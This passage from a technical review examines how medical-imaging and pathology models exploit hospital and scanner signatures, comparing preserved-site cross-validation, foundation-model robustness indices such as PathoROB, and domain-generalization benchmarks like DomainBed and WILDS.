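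- Matched populations. Researchers choose patients at the new hospital who resemble the home patients in age, symptoms and severity. A predicts 0.74 and B predicts 0.80.
- Relabelling under one rule. Readers apply the home hospital's rule to the new hospital's X-rays. A predicts 0.74 and B predicts 0.77.

These tests need enough cases. With 100 positives and 400 negatives, the 95% interval around an AUC of 0.75 extends about 0.06 in each direction. With that many cases, the first test could separate A from B, the second might, and the third probably could not. Relabelling does have the advantage of comparing two sets of labels on the same images.

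*Rethinking external validation for the target population* (Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and colleagues, 2026) applies the second approach to models that use patient records to predict death after a heart-valve procedure. In several settings, a model looked poor on outside patients, but once the researchers accounted for patient characteristics, it did as well in some subgroups as it had where it was developed. In other settings, an acceptable overall score hid poor performance in particular subgroups.

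They used the same data as the model to measure how closely each outside patient resembled the original patients. Doing this with X-rays would be risky, because a new scanner could make every patient look different. For images, it is safer to match patients on separate records such as age and symptoms.

The effects of the three factors may also depend on one another. Suppose the labelling rule makes no difference, the new scanner alone lowers the score by two points, the new patients alone lower it by four, and both together lower it by 12. If the scanner changes first, it accounts for two points and the patients for the other 10. If the patients change first, they account for four and the scanner for eight. *Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2022) proposes averaging over every possible order, which gives the Shapley value from game theory. The average here is five points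 for the scanner and seven for the patients. The shares always add up to the whole drop, but calculating them requires scores for the intermediate combinations, which the ordinary evaluation does not measure.

*Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts* (Gordaliza, Molchanova and colleagues, 2025) estimated those missing scores for networks that outline multiple sclerosis lesions on brain scans. The study used scans of 53 patients from four centres, with outlines by seven experts. When a network trained on one expert's outlines was tested against another's, the method attributed an average loss of 7.4% to labelling and 1.6% to image acquisition. When the test scans came from a new centre instead, it attributed 6.5% to acquisition and 2.6% to labelling. Encouragingly, the intended cause received the larger share both times, but the results varied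 widely, with standard deviations larger than the averages. The analysis also had no separate share for differences between patients, so any effect they had was probably counted as labelling or acquisition.

Gordaliza and colleagues estimated the missing scores by giving extra weight to the training examples most like those from the new setting. This works only if such examples exist. Rafferty and Rajan could tell four public X-ray collections apart almost perfectly, which suggests that each contains very few images that could be mistaken for another's. Estimates that relied on those few images would be unstable, so finding the missing score would require a new test set.

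### Lost shortcuts, harder cases, new labels and unfamiliar images

Even if the extra tests supported explanation A, the change of scanner could have caused the 10-point drop in two ways. The network might have learned that one scanner at the home hospital was used for sicker patients, a shortcut that is useless on a new machine. Or it might have learned to read the lungs correctly, but only at the home scanner's contrast, so that it fails on lighter or sharper images. The second case involves no shortcut, because the new images differ in a way the training data did not cover, as X-rays of children would for a network trained on adults.

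Harder cases can also lower a classifier's performance in a way that looks like the loss of a shortcut. In *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025) tested six networks trained on X-rays paired with text. All six did worse at detecting a collapsed lung when the image showed no chest drain, which the researchers take as a sign that the networks relied on the drain. They may be right, but doctors often leave small collapses undrained, and small collapses are harder to see. Comparing drained and undrained lungs with collapses of the same size would help separate the two explanations.

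The four causes should produce different patterns of results if researchers match the home hospital's patients on the suspected clue, ask radiologists to read the new hospital's images, and relabel those images using the home hospital's labeling rule.

| Cause of the drop | Network at home after matching | Radiologists at the new hospital | Network there after relabelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost shortcut | Score falls | As good as at home | Still low |
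| Harder cases | Little change | Also worse | Still low |
| Changed label definition | Little change | Seem worse until relabelling | Recovers |
| Unfamiliar images | Little change | As good as at home | Still low |

Real drops often have several causes, so their patterns will be less clear than those in the table. The first column is the most useful for judging the original score. If the network's score on its own hospital's patients falls after matching, the internal test had overstated its ability to detect the disease. With the other three causes, the internal score may have been a fair measure of how well the network did on those patients.

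Researchers can do this matching with data from a single hospital, but they need records of the clues they suspect the model is using. Badgeley and colleagues noted that the largest public X-ray collections did not include information about hospital processes.

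## Tumour slides from many hospitals

Researchers who work with tumour slides often lack the records needed for matching and know only which hospital supplied each slide. As a safeguard, they can instead divide the data so that no hospital appears in both training and testing.

Doctors diagnose nearly all cancers by examining thin slices of tissue under a microscope. The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public collection, holds scans of more than 20,000 of these slides from 24 types of tumour and hundreds of contributing sites, along with data on the patients' survival and the tumours' mutations. Researchers have trained networks to predict survival and mutations from the slides alone, often without a second collection to test them on. In *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy*, Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021) measured how much of the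 networks' apparent success depends on having the same hospitals in training and testing. They studied six cancers in more than 3,000 patients.

### How a slide reveals its hospital

Each step in preparing a slide leaves traces in the image. A laboratory freezes the tissue or fixes it in formalin, and each method produces its own flaws. Staff then stain it with two dyes, haematoxylin (blue-purple) and eosin (pink), and the colours depend on the recipe and on how long the dyes stay on. The scanner's calibration, resolution and file compression also affect the image. Patients also varied significantly between hospitals, in tumour stage for all six cancers and in age, ancestry, hormone-receptor status and three-year outcome for breast cancer.

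Howard and colleagues trained networks to name the hospital that had submitted a slide. The AUC, averaged over hospitals, ranged from 0.964 for one type of lung cancer to 0.998 for kidney cancer. A network that received only the patients' clinical details averaged 0.623, so the recorded differences between patients explain little of this. (Dataset-identity classifiers work on text too, as later examples will show.)

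The usual remedy is colour normalisation, which shifts every slide's colours towards a common standard. Classifiers could still identify the hospital afterwards, with an average AUC above 0.85 for every cancer and every method, including conversion to greyscale. Normalisation made some simple colour statistics more similar, but it had much less effect on texture (how the brightness of neighbouring pixels is related), which still differed strongly between hospitals.

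The researchers then ran a simulation to separate the effects of biology from those of staining. They took 69 breast cancer patients from a single hospital in Pittsburgh, where slide preparation should have varied little, and trained networks to pick out 23 of them as if they came from another hospital. They could make these 23 differ from the rest by including more tumours without the oestrogen receptor, which look different under the microscope, or by raising the hue, saturation and brightness of the slides by up to 5%.

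When the colours were unchanged, the networks did better when more of the 23 tumours lacked the receptor. That relationship no longer held as more of the slides had the colour change. When all 23 had the colour change, the AUC was 1.00, and the most effective normalisation lowered it only to 0.934.

Howard and colleagues conclude that hospitals are so easy to recognise more because of slide preparation than biology. The simulation shows that a slight colour shift is enough to make a hospital recognisable. But the researchers chose the size of the shift, so the simulation cannot measure how much of a real site signature comes from staining. The fact that clinical details predicted the hospital poorly is more direct evidence, although a network may also pick up differences between patients that nobody recorded.

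### Keeping each hospital in one fold

Cross-validation divides the patients into k groups called folds and tests on each fold in turn after training on the others. In the standard version, patients from one hospital end up in several folds, so the test is internal. Preserved-site cross-validation puts all of a hospital's patients in the same fold, so each test covers only hospitals that supplied no training slides. This is equivalent to leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) evaluation, with groups of hospitals held out instead of single datasets.

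If researchers assigned the hospitals to folds at random, one fold could easily receive most of the positives. Howard and colleagues choose the assignment by solving an optimisation problem. Let n(s, f) be the number of patients at hospital s with outcome f, such as "mutated" or "not mutated", and let N(f) be the total with that outcome. Let m(s, c) be 1 if hospital s goes into fold c and 0 if it does not. In perfect balance, every fold would have N(f)/k patients with outcome f. The method finds the values of m that minimise

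Σ over c and f of [Σ over s of m(s, c) × n(s, f) − N(f)/k]²,

under the condition that, for each hospital s, the values m(s, c) add up to 1 over all folds. The sum measures how far the folds are from balance, and the condition ensures that each hospital belongs to exactly one fold.

Take six invented hospitals and three folds.

| Hospital | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 10 |
| B | 12 | 28 |
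| C | 8 | 12 |
| D | 10 | 30 |
| E | 10 | 10 |
| F | 0 | 30 |

There are 60 positives and 120 negatives, so each of the three folds should have 20 positives and 40 negatives. Pairing the hospitals in alphabetical order gives folds of 32 and 38, 18 and 42, and 10 and 40, with a total squared error of 256. Pairing A with F, B with C and D with E gives an error of zero.

As in LODO, the hospitals left in training can still differ in prevalence. With A and F left out, predicting from the hospital alone gives an AUC of 0.61 on the other four. The shortcut can also affect the test. Without detecting any disease, a network that learned to favour a certain shade of pink might score all of A's slides above all of F's, giving an AUC of 0.875, or the reverse, giving 0.125.

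With the real data, the method achieved perfect balance for 32 of the 58 outcomes that Howard and colleagues studied. It left large imbalances for seven, all in colorectal cancer, for which fewer hospitals had supplied patients.

### Which predictions survived

Over the 58 outcomes, the AUC was 0.069 lower on average with preserved-site than with standard cross-validation. The change ranged from a gain of 0.042 to a loss of 0.291. Of the 56 outcomes that networks had predicted better than chance under the standard method, the AUC fell for 51, and for 20 it was no longer significantly better than chance.

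| Outcome | Cancer | Standard AUC | Preserved-site AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic ancestry | Breast | 0.798 | 0.507 |
| Genetic ancestry | Colorectal | 0.883 | 0.795 |
| RHOA mutation | Head and neck | 0.733 | 0.470 |
| ALK gene fusion | Lung (adenocarcinoma) | 0.637 | 0.417 |
| No progression within three years | Lung (squamous) | 0.589 | 0.485 |

Performance mostly changed little for features that pathologists can see, such as a tumour's grade and subtype, and for some mutations. Networks could still predict BRAF mutations and microsatellite instability (a fault in DNA repair) in colorectal cancer, and earlier networks for both had also worked on outside collections. This agreement is encouraging for the method, but two outcomes are a weak check. Some of the 20 losses may be due to chance, because several of the mutations were rare. The AUCs well below 0.5 could also be due to chance,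 or to a shortcut whose link to the outcome was reversed in the left-out hospitals.

An obvious explanation for the ancestry result is that hospitals serve different populations. The University of Chicago was the only hospital where most of the breast cancer patients had African ancestry (17 of the 20 in the analysis). Networks from standard cross-validation wrongly attributed African ancestry to patients with European ancestry there more often than networks from preserved-site cross-validation did. But only three patients there had European ancestry, and the researchers tested the difference on 2,206 image tiles as though these were independent, so the example illustrates the shortcut but is weak evidence for it.

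A drop in performance under preserved-site cross-validation, like any held-out gap, may have causes other than a shortcut. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) gives a worked example with three centres whose devices shift some of the measurements. Accuracy was 93.0% when all three centres appeared in training and 76.7% when each was left out in turn. The guide names site shortcuts as the main risk of testing on centres seen in training. But every centre supplied 100 positives and 100 negatives, so knowing the centre would not help predict the label. The 16-point drop must therefore come from the unfamiliar devices.

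Something similar probably explains part of the loss in TCGA. With one type of colour normalisation, the share of predictable outcomes that networks could no longer predict fell from 36% to 18%, even though the hospitals were still easy to recognise, so unfamiliar colours may have caused some of the original failures. Howard and colleagues suggest that normalisation makes staining differences subtler, so that networks learn more biology. They also warn that their method can hide a real biological association that exists at only one hospital, and that all the hospitals belong to one collection, which may have its own signature.

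Howard and colleagues analysed each cancer separately. Studies that pool cancers have more difficulty separating the effect of the hospital from that of the cancer type, because each of TCGA's source-site codes stands for one hospital and one type of cancer. *When Are Multimodal Predictions Biologically Supported?* (2026) used five large pretrained networks to predict whether a tumour had many mutations. The AUC was 0.84–0.88 over all patients and 0.60–0.69 within source sites. Some cancers have far more mutations than others, so the AUC would also fall within sites if a network only recognised the type of cancer. Recognising the hospital probably contributed too, because even within a single cancer type, more of the patients with the most extreme scores came from particular hospitals than the hospitals' differing mutation rates could explain.

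### Hospital signatures in pretrained pathology models

Many researchers now start from a pathology foundation model instead of training a network for each outcome. Developers train such a model on millions of unlabelled pieces of tissue images. The model turns each small square of a slide, called a patch, into a list of numbers called features, and researchers then train a simple classifier on the features.

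Developers reported that these models did better on new data, but *Do Histopathological Foundation Models Eliminate Batch Effects?* found that the models' features still contained distinct hospital signatures, which colour normalisation did not remove. The models learn these signatures because training without labels rewards capturing whatever recurs in the images, including the staining common to all of a laboratory's slides.

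de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, compared ten publicly available models. They took 2,000 patches from TCGA, covering five cancers and five medical centres. A simple classifier that used the models' features identified the centre with 93–99% accuracy and the type of cancer with only 69–83%. The models that were better for recognising cancers also tended to be better for recognising centres, so some of the success with cancers may have depended on centre signatures.

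Their second classifier gave each patch the most common label among its nearest neighbours, the patches with the most similar features. When it confused breast and colon cancer, the researchers checked which centres the neighbours whose label differed from the patch's came from. If the centre made no difference, a fifth of these neighbours would come from the same centre as the misclassified patch. For a model called Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest ones did.

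### The robustness index

De Jong and colleagues introduced a robustness index to compare models. For each patch, they count how many of its 50 nearest neighbours have the same type of cancer and how many come from the same centre. They then add up each count over all patches and divide the first total by the second. Phikon-v2 scored lowest of the six models in the table.

| Model | Original robustness index |
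|---|---|
| Phikon-v2 | 0.74 |
| Phikon | 0.84 |
| UNI | 0.88 |
| UNI2-h | 0.93 |
| Virchow | 0.93 |
| Virchow2 | 1.20 |

Of the ten models, only Virchow2 scored above 1, which means that cancer type had more influence than the centre did on which patches were neighbours.

Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology*, refined the index and made it the central measure of PathoROB, a public benchmark with four datasets, 28 biological classes and 34 medical centres. The new version ignores neighbours that match a patch in both class and centre, or in neither, because they cannot show which of the two brought the patches together. Let SO be the number of neighbours with the same class from another centre, and OS the number with another class from the same centre. With both counts added up over all patches,

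robustness index = SO / (SO + OS).

Suppose a tumour patch from hospital A has these ten nearest neighbours.

| | Tumour | Normal tissue |
|---|---|---|
| From hospital A | 5 | 1 |
| From other hospitals | 3 | 1 |

The original index for this patch is (5 + 3)/(5 + 1) = 1.33, and the new one is 3/(3 + 1) = 0.75. The five tumour neighbours from A are counted in both the numerator and the denominator of the original index, so it is above 1 exactly when the new one is above 0.5.

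Kömen and colleagues tested 20 models, and none was fully robust. The scores ranged from 0.463 to 0.877, according to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (Ebbert and Della Corte, 2025). The score also depends heavily on the tissue. In *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026) measured it separately for slides from TCGA, lymph nodes from the Camelyon collection and slides from the Tolkach collection.

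| Model | TCGA | Camelyon | Tolkach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon-v2 | 0.619 | 0.019 | 0.768 |
| Prov-GigaPath | 0.737 | 0.382 | 0.746 |
| UNI2-h | 0.803 | 0.544 | 0.923 |
| Virchow2 | 0.822 | 0.799 | 0.954 |
| GenBio-PathFM | 0.838 | 0.862 | 0.959 |

Phikon-v2's score of 0.019 means that when a neighbour matched a patch in only tissue or only hospital, the match was nearly always the hospital. Yet Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, found that a nearest-neighbour classifier using the model's features still separated tumour from normal tissue in Camelyon with 95% accuracy on an ordinary test. Most of the close neighbours matched a patch in both tissue and hospital, so the classifier could be right without comparing tissue across hospitals. Patches from a new hospital would have no such neighbours in the training data.

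The index also leaves out many patches. It counts a patch only if at least one of its neighbours matches it in exactly one respect, and in Camelyon this was true of only 10–46% of patches, depending on the model. Grisi and colleagues proposed a measure that covers every patch. It compares the distance to the nearest patches of the same tissue from other hospitals with the distance to the nearest patches of other tissue from the same hospital. The two measures ranked the models similarly. Even for Virchow2, one of the best models, the new measure found that 13% of patches were at least as close to different tissue from their own hospital as to the same tissue from elsewhere. For the worst model, Hibou-L, the figure was 99%.

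### From signature to wrong diagnosis

A classifier built on a model's features can gain from the hospital signature only if hospital and diagnosis are linked in the training data, however low the model's index is. PathoROB therefore includes a stress test, in which researchers train classifiers on a series of datasets where the link between hospital and tissue grows from none to complete.

BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where several of the researchers work, describes one resulting error. A classifier that had learned to associate a hospital with healthy tissue confidently labelled a clearly malignant patch from that hospital as normal.

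Grisi and colleagues repeated the stress test on 20 models and found that models that scored better on their measure lost less performance. The rank correlations were 0.88 to 0.93 when the test patches came from the same hospitals as the training patches, and 0.64 to 0.85 when they came from new ones. The researchers expected the lower correlations at new hospitals, where unfamiliar slides also affect performance. They also tested four models that summarise whole slides, using prostate biopsies from two centres. Averaged over the range of links, the shortcut reduced these models' above-chance performance at the training hospitals by between 6.5% and 24.5%.

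But a strong signature does not always mean poor performance on new material. Ebbert and Della Corte tested seven models on nine prostate slides, each from a different patient at the same Dutch institution. Classifiers identified a patch's slide with 81–90% accuracy. They graded patches with 72–80% accuracy when their training data included other patches from the same slide, and with 47–60% accuracy when it did not. The model with the most recognisable slides, HistoEncoder, also had the highest grading accuracy on left-out slides. Its developers had trained it only on prostate tissue, which may have strengthened both signals. Nine slides are too few to rank the models with confidence, but the result suggests that a model's signature alone is not enough to judge it by.

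### Scale and variety of the training data

On average, models trained on more data are more robust. Ebbert and Della Corte quote a correlation of 0.692 between training data size and robustness in the PathoROB results. BIFOLD reports that the best performers were larger models with more diverse training data and models that learn from images and text together. Virchow2 has the same architecture as Virchow but was trained on about twice as many slides (3.1 million against 1.5 million). It scored 1.20 on the original index, while Virchow scored 0.93.

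There are also clear exceptions. Phikon-v2 is larger than Phikon and was trained on more than ten times as many patches, but it was slightly less robust on the original index. The compact model H0-mini did about as well as the larger H-optimus-0 in Filiot and colleagues' tests. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) cites a study that put the same slides through different scanners and found that neither model size nor the scale of pretraining reliably predicted robustness.

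The most surprising exception is a network trained on everyday photographs, which Grisi and colleagues included for comparison. Its robustness index in Camelyon was 0.561, higher than that of 12 of the 20 pathology models, but it was the worst of all 21 at recognising tumours, so it would be a poor replacement. Its robustness still shows that training on tissue can make hospital differences more prominent, presumably because a model that learns to distinguish fine details of tissue also learns those of staining.

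Variety probably matters more than quantity, but these comparisons can't confirm it because the models also differ in size, training method and source of slides. Scale also hasn't removed the hospital signature. In Camelyon, a classifier could still identify the hospital from Virchow2's features with 96% accuracy. The more robust models differ from the others in that tissue has more influence than the hospital on which patches they treat as similar.

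### Removing hospital information

Kömen and colleagues tried to correct existing models without retraining them, by normalising the slides' colours and statistically adjusting the features to make them more alike across hospitals. Ebbert and Della Corte report that performance still dropped across medical centres when the two corrections were combined. The journal version of the study, *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology* (2026), concludes that such corrections reduce but do not eliminate the risk of diagnostic errors.

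Adversarial training penalises a network when its features can be used to identify the hospital. Zhang (2025), in *Hospital-Specific Bias in Patch-Based Pathology Models*, left the foundation models unchanged and added a small trainable layer that rewrites their features. One classifier predicts the disease from the rewritten features, and another predicts the hospital. During training, the algorithm improves the hospital classifier while adjusting the layer to make the hospital harder to identify and the disease easier to predict.

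| Model | Hospital AUC before | Hospital AUC after | Disease AUC before | Disease AUC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow | 0.91 | 0.49 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| UNI2-h | 0.96 | 0.51 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Phikon | 0.98 | 0.74 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Phikon-v2 | 0.99 | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

The method made the hospital much harder to identify and barely worsened diagnosis, but the test was easy. The data came from 80 breast cancer slides, 20 from each of four hospitals, all from white women aged 60 to 79. Zhang kept only patches that another foundation model had already classified correctly and with high confidence. All four hospitals also contributed training data, so the results do not show whether the method helps at a new one. Zhang also does not describe training a new hospital classifier on the rewritten features. Such a classifier might have found traces that the original one missed, much as Kim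 and colleagues could still read patients' sex from X-ray features after trying to remove it.

*Quantifying and Mitigating Hospital Domain Bias in Pathology Foundation Models* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the method maintained or improved disease classification, particularly on data from outside the training hospitals, which is the more relevant test. The method will probably still work poorly when hospital and diagnosis are strongly linked, as they were in the COVID-19 image sets. For this reason, de Jong and colleagues doubt that anyone can fully remove a centre's influence afterwards without losing medical information.

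Pathologists can scan the same slide on several machines, an option radiologists mostly lack. *Contrastive fine-tuning* uses a public collection with 46 types of human tissue, stained in 13 ways and scanned on seven machines. The researchers train a model to match a patch from one combination of stain and scanner to the same spot among 900 patches from another. All 900 have the same stain and scanner, so recognising those does not help the model find the match, and it has to rely on the tissue.

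This raised the robustness index of all seven models tested, by between 0.048 and 0.366, and brought most of them to about 0.9. The researchers had used PathoROB to choose which version of each model to keep, which inflates those scores. But average results also improved on tests of gene-expression prediction and tumour classification that they had not used to make that choice.

Filiot and colleagues, at the company Waiv, report similar gains from their own fine-tuning method. Over ten models, the average index rose from 0.72 to 0.87. Before fine-tuning, Phikon-v2's features for the Camelyon slides grouped largely by hospital, regardless of whether a patch contained cancer. Afterwards they grouped by cancer instead of hospital, although none of the five hospitals had supplied slides for the fine-tuning. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream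 performance* points out that Filiot and colleagues have not disclosed their method, so nobody else can reproduce it. In *Low-Rank Adaptations for increased Generalization in Foundation Model features*, Bøe, Kleppe and colleagues (2026) instead trained a small add-on with heavily altered images and found fewer signs of the source dataset in the features.

Modest measures may be enough for some tasks. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* tested seven AI models on soft-tissue tumours under controlled changes of stain and scanner. Several foundation models still performed well, particularly when the training data included a few slides with different staining. Such experiments keep the patients the same, as does fine-tuning on repeated scans of the same tissue. They can show that a model works on another laboratory's slides, but they do not address the differences in ancestry, tumour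 stage and survival that Howard and colleagues found between hospitals.

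## Image benchmarks that hold out one domain

Machine-learning researchers outside medicine use a test much like preserved-site cross-validation, with domains in place of hospitals. A domain can be a style of picture, a camera location or one of several published datasets. Researchers in domain generalization try to train models on several domains so that the models also work on a domain that was not in the training data.

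### DomainBed and WILDS

By 2020, researchers had published more than thirty training methods for this purpose, but had tested them on different datasets, with different networks and different amounts of tuning. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced a common testbed, DomainBed, with seven image datasets, each divided into domains. PACS contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of seven kinds of object. Terra Incognita contains wildlife pictures taken by automatic cameras at four locations. VLCS combines four older photograph collections, so each of its domains is a source dataset.

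The researchers left out each domain in turn (the sketches in PACS, for example) and averaged the accuracies. They compared ordinary training, which minimises the average error over the training images, with eight special methods. Some of these make a network's internal values similar across domains, and others give more weight to the domains with the largest errors. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for features on which the same final classifier works best in every training domain.

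After training 45,900 networks, they found almost no difference between ordinary training, which averaged 67.0% accuracy over the seven datasets, and the best special method, which averaged 67.2%. Ordinary training also beat the best published results on the four datasets where they made that comparison, for example by 85.7% to 84.5% on PACS. They attribute this to a larger network, more varied alterations of the training images and careful tuning. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026), which offers a similar testbed for models that combine several types of data, attributes most of the earlier gains to inconsistent evaluation.

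WILDS, a second suite from the same period, collects data in which the differences between domains arise in real use, such as satellite images and tissue slides. Its Camelyon17 dataset tests whether models can recognise tumours in tissue from five hospitals. Researchers train on three hospitals and keep one to choose a model and one for the final test. Special methods did badly here too, and in early tests two of them were more than 10 percentage points less accurate than ordinary training. Because the test hospital is fixed, though, such a result depends heavily on whatever is unusual about that hospital's laboratory.

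### Choosing a model without the left-out domain

Every training method has settings that someone must choose, such as how strongly to penalise differences between domains. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried 20 random combinations for each method and left-out domain, and compared three ways of choosing among them.

- Training-domain validation keeps back a fifth of the images from each training domain and picks the network that does best on them.
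- Leave-one-domain-out cross-validation repeats the whole test inside the training data. It leaves out each training domain in turn, picks the settings with the best average and retrains on all the training domains.
- Test-domain validation picks the network that does best on a sample from the left-out domain.

Test-domain validation means choosing a model by its performance on the left-out domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider this a valid way to benchmark, because the domain is then no longer unseen. Suppose two networks do equally well on the training domains, but one of them relies on a shortcut. Only results on the left-out domain can show which one does, so a researcher who uses those results to choose between the networks has used the information that the test should withhold.

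The choice of validation data can have a large effect. On a dataset of coloured digits, ordinary training scored 52.0% and IRM 51.8% with training-domain validation. With test-domain validation, the scores were 58.5% and 70.2%. IRM's 12-point advantage appeared only when the researchers could check models against labels from the left-out domain, even though they limited each method to 20 checks. A hospital that buys a classifier cannot do this until it has collected labelled images of its own.

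Pretraining can also give a network information about the left-out domain. Most networks are pretrained on a large image collection, and if that collection consists of labelled photographs, the photographs in PACS are hardly an unseen domain. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024) therefore recommends pretraining without labels, or not pretraining at all, and testing on several domains.

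The problem has grown as collections of training images have grown. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* examined CLIP, a type of network that learns from captioned web images. The researchers built training sets without the styles used in the test, and found that much of CLIP's usual performance came from having seen images in those styles. In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2025) divided DomainBed's images by how well a pretrained network already matched each one to its label. Recent methods did very well on the well-matched images, but every method struggled with the rest.

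*Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) reports that its new method improved average accuracy by 2.1 to 4.2 points on three of the DomainBed datasets. In its PACS tests, networks with ordinary training scored 93.2% on photographs and 37.6% on sketches when each was the left-out domain. Pretraining on photographs would produce such a difference, but sketches may also be harder to classify.

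### Natural and planted shifts in clinical data

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz thought some of their datasets might be unrealistic, because anyone who wanted to classify cartoons could label a few. They suggested using medical images from different hospitals instead. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues, 2021) adapted DomainBed to X-rays and intensive-care records, and compared ordinary training with seven domain-generalization methods.

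The X-ray networks were trained on the Boston and Stanford collections and tested on the Spanish one. Ordinary training gave an AUC of 0.718 for pneumonia, compared with 0.841 for a network trained on Spanish images. The best special method reached 0.756, but the ordinary score varied by about 0.05 between repetitions, so the improvement may be due to chance. When networks had to recognise eight findings at once, ordinary training did slightly better than every special method, with an average AUC of 0.862.

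The intensive-care task was to predict from the first 48 hours of a patient's stay whether the patient would die in hospital. Using records of 30,680 American patients, the researchers trained networks on patients from the Midwest, West and Northeast and tested them on patients from the South. The AUC was 0.879, slightly higher than the 0.852 of a network trained on southern patients. The South's demographics had seemed the most distinctive of the four regions, but leaving the South out of training did not make the task harder. The researchers concluded that this split could not show whether a special method helps.

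They then added shortcuts of known strength. In one experiment, they gave the network an extra fact about each patient that matched the true outcome at a chosen rate. The rate varied between the training regions and was always 10% in the South. A network that relied entirely on this fact would have an AUC of 0.10 there, by the formula used earlier for site identity.

| Average agreement in the training regions | Ordinary training, AUC in the South | Best special method, AUC in the South |
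|---|---|---|
| No fact added | 0.879 | 0.876 |
| 50% | 0.865 | 0.872 |
| 70% | 0.694 | 0.726 |
| 90% | 0.305 | 0.400 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that special methods help significantly only when the planted correlation is extreme. Even then, the best of them ranked patients worse than random guessing. The table also favors these methods, because each row shows only whichever of the seven did best.

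The choice of data for model selection made a much larger difference. The researchers had set aside some patients from hospitals with no recorded region and made the planted fact agree with the outcome half the time, so that it could not help predict the outcome. When they used these patients to choose among the networks in the bottom row, ordinary training improved from 0.305 to 0.678, and the best special method reached 0.733. Selecting models on a small dataset in which the shortcut fails therefore helped more than any of the special methods, but the researchers had to know the shortcut to create that dataset.

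Greater differences between the training regions also helped. In another experiment, the researchers distorted each patient's recorded weight according to whether the patient died, and reversed the distortion in the South. When they varied the distortion's strength more between the training regions, the score for ordinary training rose from 0.388 to 0.556, and the score for the best special method rose from 0.440 to 0.655. With a stronger distortion, no method scored above 0.29 if the researchers chose networks using only the training regions.

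Lastly, they removed patients to create a link between sex and death. In the Midwest, 80% of the remaining men and 5% of the women died, while in the South, 10% of the men and 50% of the women did. Ordinary training scored 0.766 and the best special method scored 0.782. When the network also received the patient's sex directly, no method scored above 0.657. This shortcut is the closest to the hospital shortcut, since it comes from which patients are in the data, and the special methods barely helped against it.

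### Coloured digits and the choice of domains

The planted shortcuts lowered the score because the researchers had made them reverse in the South. A left-out domain tests for reliance on a shortcut only if the shortcut fails or reverses there, which may not happen with natural domains.

In the coloured-digits benchmark, each image shows a handwritten digit in red or green, and the network must classify the digit as low (0 to 4) or high (5 to 9). A quarter of the labels are wrong at random, so a network that identifies every digit correctly from its shape has 75% accuracy in every domain. Colour matches the label for 90% of the images in one domain, 80% in another and 10% in the third.

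Suppose that all domains are the same size and that a network follows whichever clue, colour or shape, fits the pooled training data better.

| Colour agrees with the label in training | Average | Clue learned | Colour agrees in the left-out domain | Accuracy there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90%, 80% | 85% | Colour | 10% | 10% |
| 80%, 10% | 45% | Shape | 90% | 75% |
| 90%, 10% | 50% | Shape | 80% | 75% |
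| 90%, 80%, 70% | 80% | Colour | 10% | 10% |
| 90%, 80%, 20% | 63% | Shape | 10% | 75% |
| 85%, 80% | 82.5% | Colour | 90% | 90% |

The top three rows are the rounds of the standard benchmark, and their average is 53%, close to the 52.0% that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz measured for ordinary training. The measured score probably combines two rounds in which the network learned the right clue with one in which it learned the wrong one, even though it looks like the result of guessing.

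The same reasoning explains why the accuracy of ordinary training fell to 34.2% when the researchers chose settings by leave-one-domain-out cross-validation. In the second row, the training domains have agreement rates of 80% and 10%. A network trained on just one of them learns its colour rule and scores 10–20% on the other, while a network that has learned nothing scores 50%. This way of choosing therefore favours settings under which the network barely learns. The average over the three rounds would then be about (10 + 50 + 50)/3, or 37%.

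The next two rows show how an additional training domain can change the result. Salaudeen and Koyejo (2022), in *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations*, left out the reversed domain in both tests. Networks still failed there when the added training domain had 70% agreement, but the failure nearly disappeared when colour mostly opposed the label in the added domain. A good score on the left-out domain can therefore mean that the training data happened to contain a counterexample, and the same method could fail on data without one.

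The bottom row is the most worrying for anyone who relies on a held-out score. Colour agrees with the label in all three domains, so the network learns colour and scores 90% on the left-out domain, while a network that used the shapes would score 75%. The test therefore favours the shortcut over the real skill, and there is no held-out gap to suggest a problem.

The left-out domain can expose the shortcut without completely reversing it. The shortcut only has to become less useful than the real signal, which in this example means agreeing with the label less than 75% of the time. If colour agreed with the label half the time in the left-out domain, the colour-reading network would score 50%, clearly worse than the other network. If agreement fell only from 85% to 76%, the colour-reading network would still score higher.

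Most of DomainBed doesn't test this. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that in every dataset except the coloured digits, the domain changes what the images look like but probably not how the image relates to the label. *OoD-Bench* (2022) calls the first kind of change diversity shift and the second correlation shift. A network trained on photographs may fail on sketches because the images are unfamiliar, not because it has lost a shortcut. This may also be why special methods showed so little benefit. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) argues that such methods suit datasets with a simple shortcut that changes strongly between domains, and help less with the subtler, more complicated shifts in DomainBed.

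### Accuracy on the line

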